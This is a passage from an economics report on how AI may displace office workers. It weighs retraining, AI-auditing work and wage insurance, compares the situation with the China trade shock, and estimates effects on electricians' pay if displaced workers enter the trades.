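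A high score is better evidence that someone could get through a period without work than that they would keep their wage premium. Of the four measures, savings correlate most strongly with exposure (0.59, compared with 0.23 for transferable skills). Savings let people search for longer, but most studies find that savings do little to raise pay in the next job.

The measure of transferable skills is also less reliable if AI affects many occupations at once. An analyst's skills look transferable because many other jobs use them today. If language models lower the value of analysis in all of those jobs, having many to choose from won't help the analyst much. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge this problem, which affects almost any forecast based on earlier job losses.

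### Retraining, income insurance or learning to work with AI

People who agree that some office workers will lose out disagree about what would help. *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026), from the American technology policy organisation SCSP, argues that AI can mostly assist workers instead of replacing them if governments and firms build training programmes now. Acting early makes sense because a five-year apprenticeship is little use to someone who has already run out of money. But it requires predicting which jobs will be worth training for, and public programmes have a poor record at that.

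Others think workers should build on what they already know. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) argues against retraining displaced workers as software engineers. It recommends that a former paralegal learn to check AI-drafted contracts for invented clauses, and that a former financial analyst learn to audit AI-generated valuation models. This training would be much cheaper than starting again. In the example above, an analyst who kept a $75,000 job by spending a few months learning new tools would do better than one who became an electrician.

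Checking documents may take fewer people than writing them did, so there may not be enough of this work. Pay data give modest support for moving into it. Koll and colleagues found a premium of about 4% for skills in using AI tools, but exposed workers in Hyman and colleagues' study gained less when they aimed for another exposed job. The American Enterprise Institute's *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy* (2025) recommends combining AI literacy with emotional intelligence, critical thinking and adaptability. A column in the Miami Herald objects that a similar list from a recruitment firm describes desirable traits and is "not a transition plan for laid-off workers".

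A third approach is to protect people's incomes whatever they do next. Wage insurance, for example, pays part of the difference between a person's old wage and a lower new one. If it covered half the gap, an analyst who went from $75,000 to $60,000 would get $7,500 a year while the insurance lasted. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered something similar to older workers, and Jacobs and Canedy cite evidence that it helped them find work sooner and earn more in the long run. Wage insurance, unlike retraining, doesn't depend on guessing which occupations will last, but it pays nothing to graduates who never get a first job.

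The debate draws heavily on the China shock, the surge in Chinese imports that eliminated many American factory jobs from the 1990s onward. In the podcast *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (Economic Innovation Group, 2026), the economist Adam Ozimek argues that many people have learned the wrong lesson from it. The most affected industries employed about six million workers in 1991, around 60% of whom had no education beyond high school. The lowest-paid third suffered lasting losses in earnings, often because they stayed in the same area or moved to another industry that imports then hit. The most skilled workers also lost jobs, but they moved to other industries or places and lost no earnings in the long run.

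Places followed the same pattern. Raleigh, North Carolina, and San Jose, California, were among the areas most exposed to Chinese imports, but they had many educated residents and did well. AI mainly affects educated workers, so Ozimek thinks these workers may adapt better than the factory workers did. He wants a safety net that helps people regardless of why they lost their jobs, and wage subsidies for low-paid workers.

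The comparison with the China shock is reassuring only if educated workers can again move to less exposed jobs. When a shoe factory closed, its accountant could do the same work for a hospital, because Chinese imports hadn't made accounting cheaper. A language model could affect accounting at both the factory and the hospital. Nearly six times as many people work in highly exposed jobs today as worked in the industries Ozimek describes, although most of those in exposed jobs today may never lose them. The China shock is better evidence that clerical workers with few savings will need help than that analysts will manage without it.

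### If many people enter the trades, or robots follow

Pay in the trades could fall if large numbers of displaced office workers moved there. Suppose 1% of the most exposed workers, or 347,000 people, joined the 821,000 electricians already working. With the formula used earlier for grant writers, and Althoff and Reichardt's σ of 1.57, electricians' pay would fall by about 20%, from $63,190 to roughly $50,500, slightly less than the median for all workers. The analyst who could earn $50,000 elsewhere would then be unlikely to recoup the cost of retraining. With a σ of 4, electricians' pay would fall only to about $57,900.

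This calculation assumes that demand for electrical work stays the same at any given price, but demand is growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 75,900 more electrician jobs by 2035, partly because data centres for AI need so much power. That is less than a quarter of the 347,000. Some of that growth depends on companies continuing to build data centres, so electricians depend on AI more than their exposure scores suggest.

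Apprenticeships would slow the fall in pay because employers and unions take on only so many trainees. This limit protects qualified electricians much as a licence protects lawyers. But many of the people who can't get a place would probably compete for jobs that anyone can enter quickly, such as childcare, which is Manning and Aguirre's example.

Robots are a bigger risk for people who retrain later in life, since they have less time to earn back the cost. Someone who starts an apprenticeship at 40 and would otherwise earn $50,000 will break even at 47 only if electricians' pay holds up until then. Robots may be able to do some of the work before that. The bureau notes that wiring a new building is often simpler than maintaining an old one, where the wires are harder to get at. If robots can wire new buildings but can't trace a fault behind an old wall, Autor and Thompson's model predicts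 higher pay for electricians who do repairs, but only until robots can do those too.
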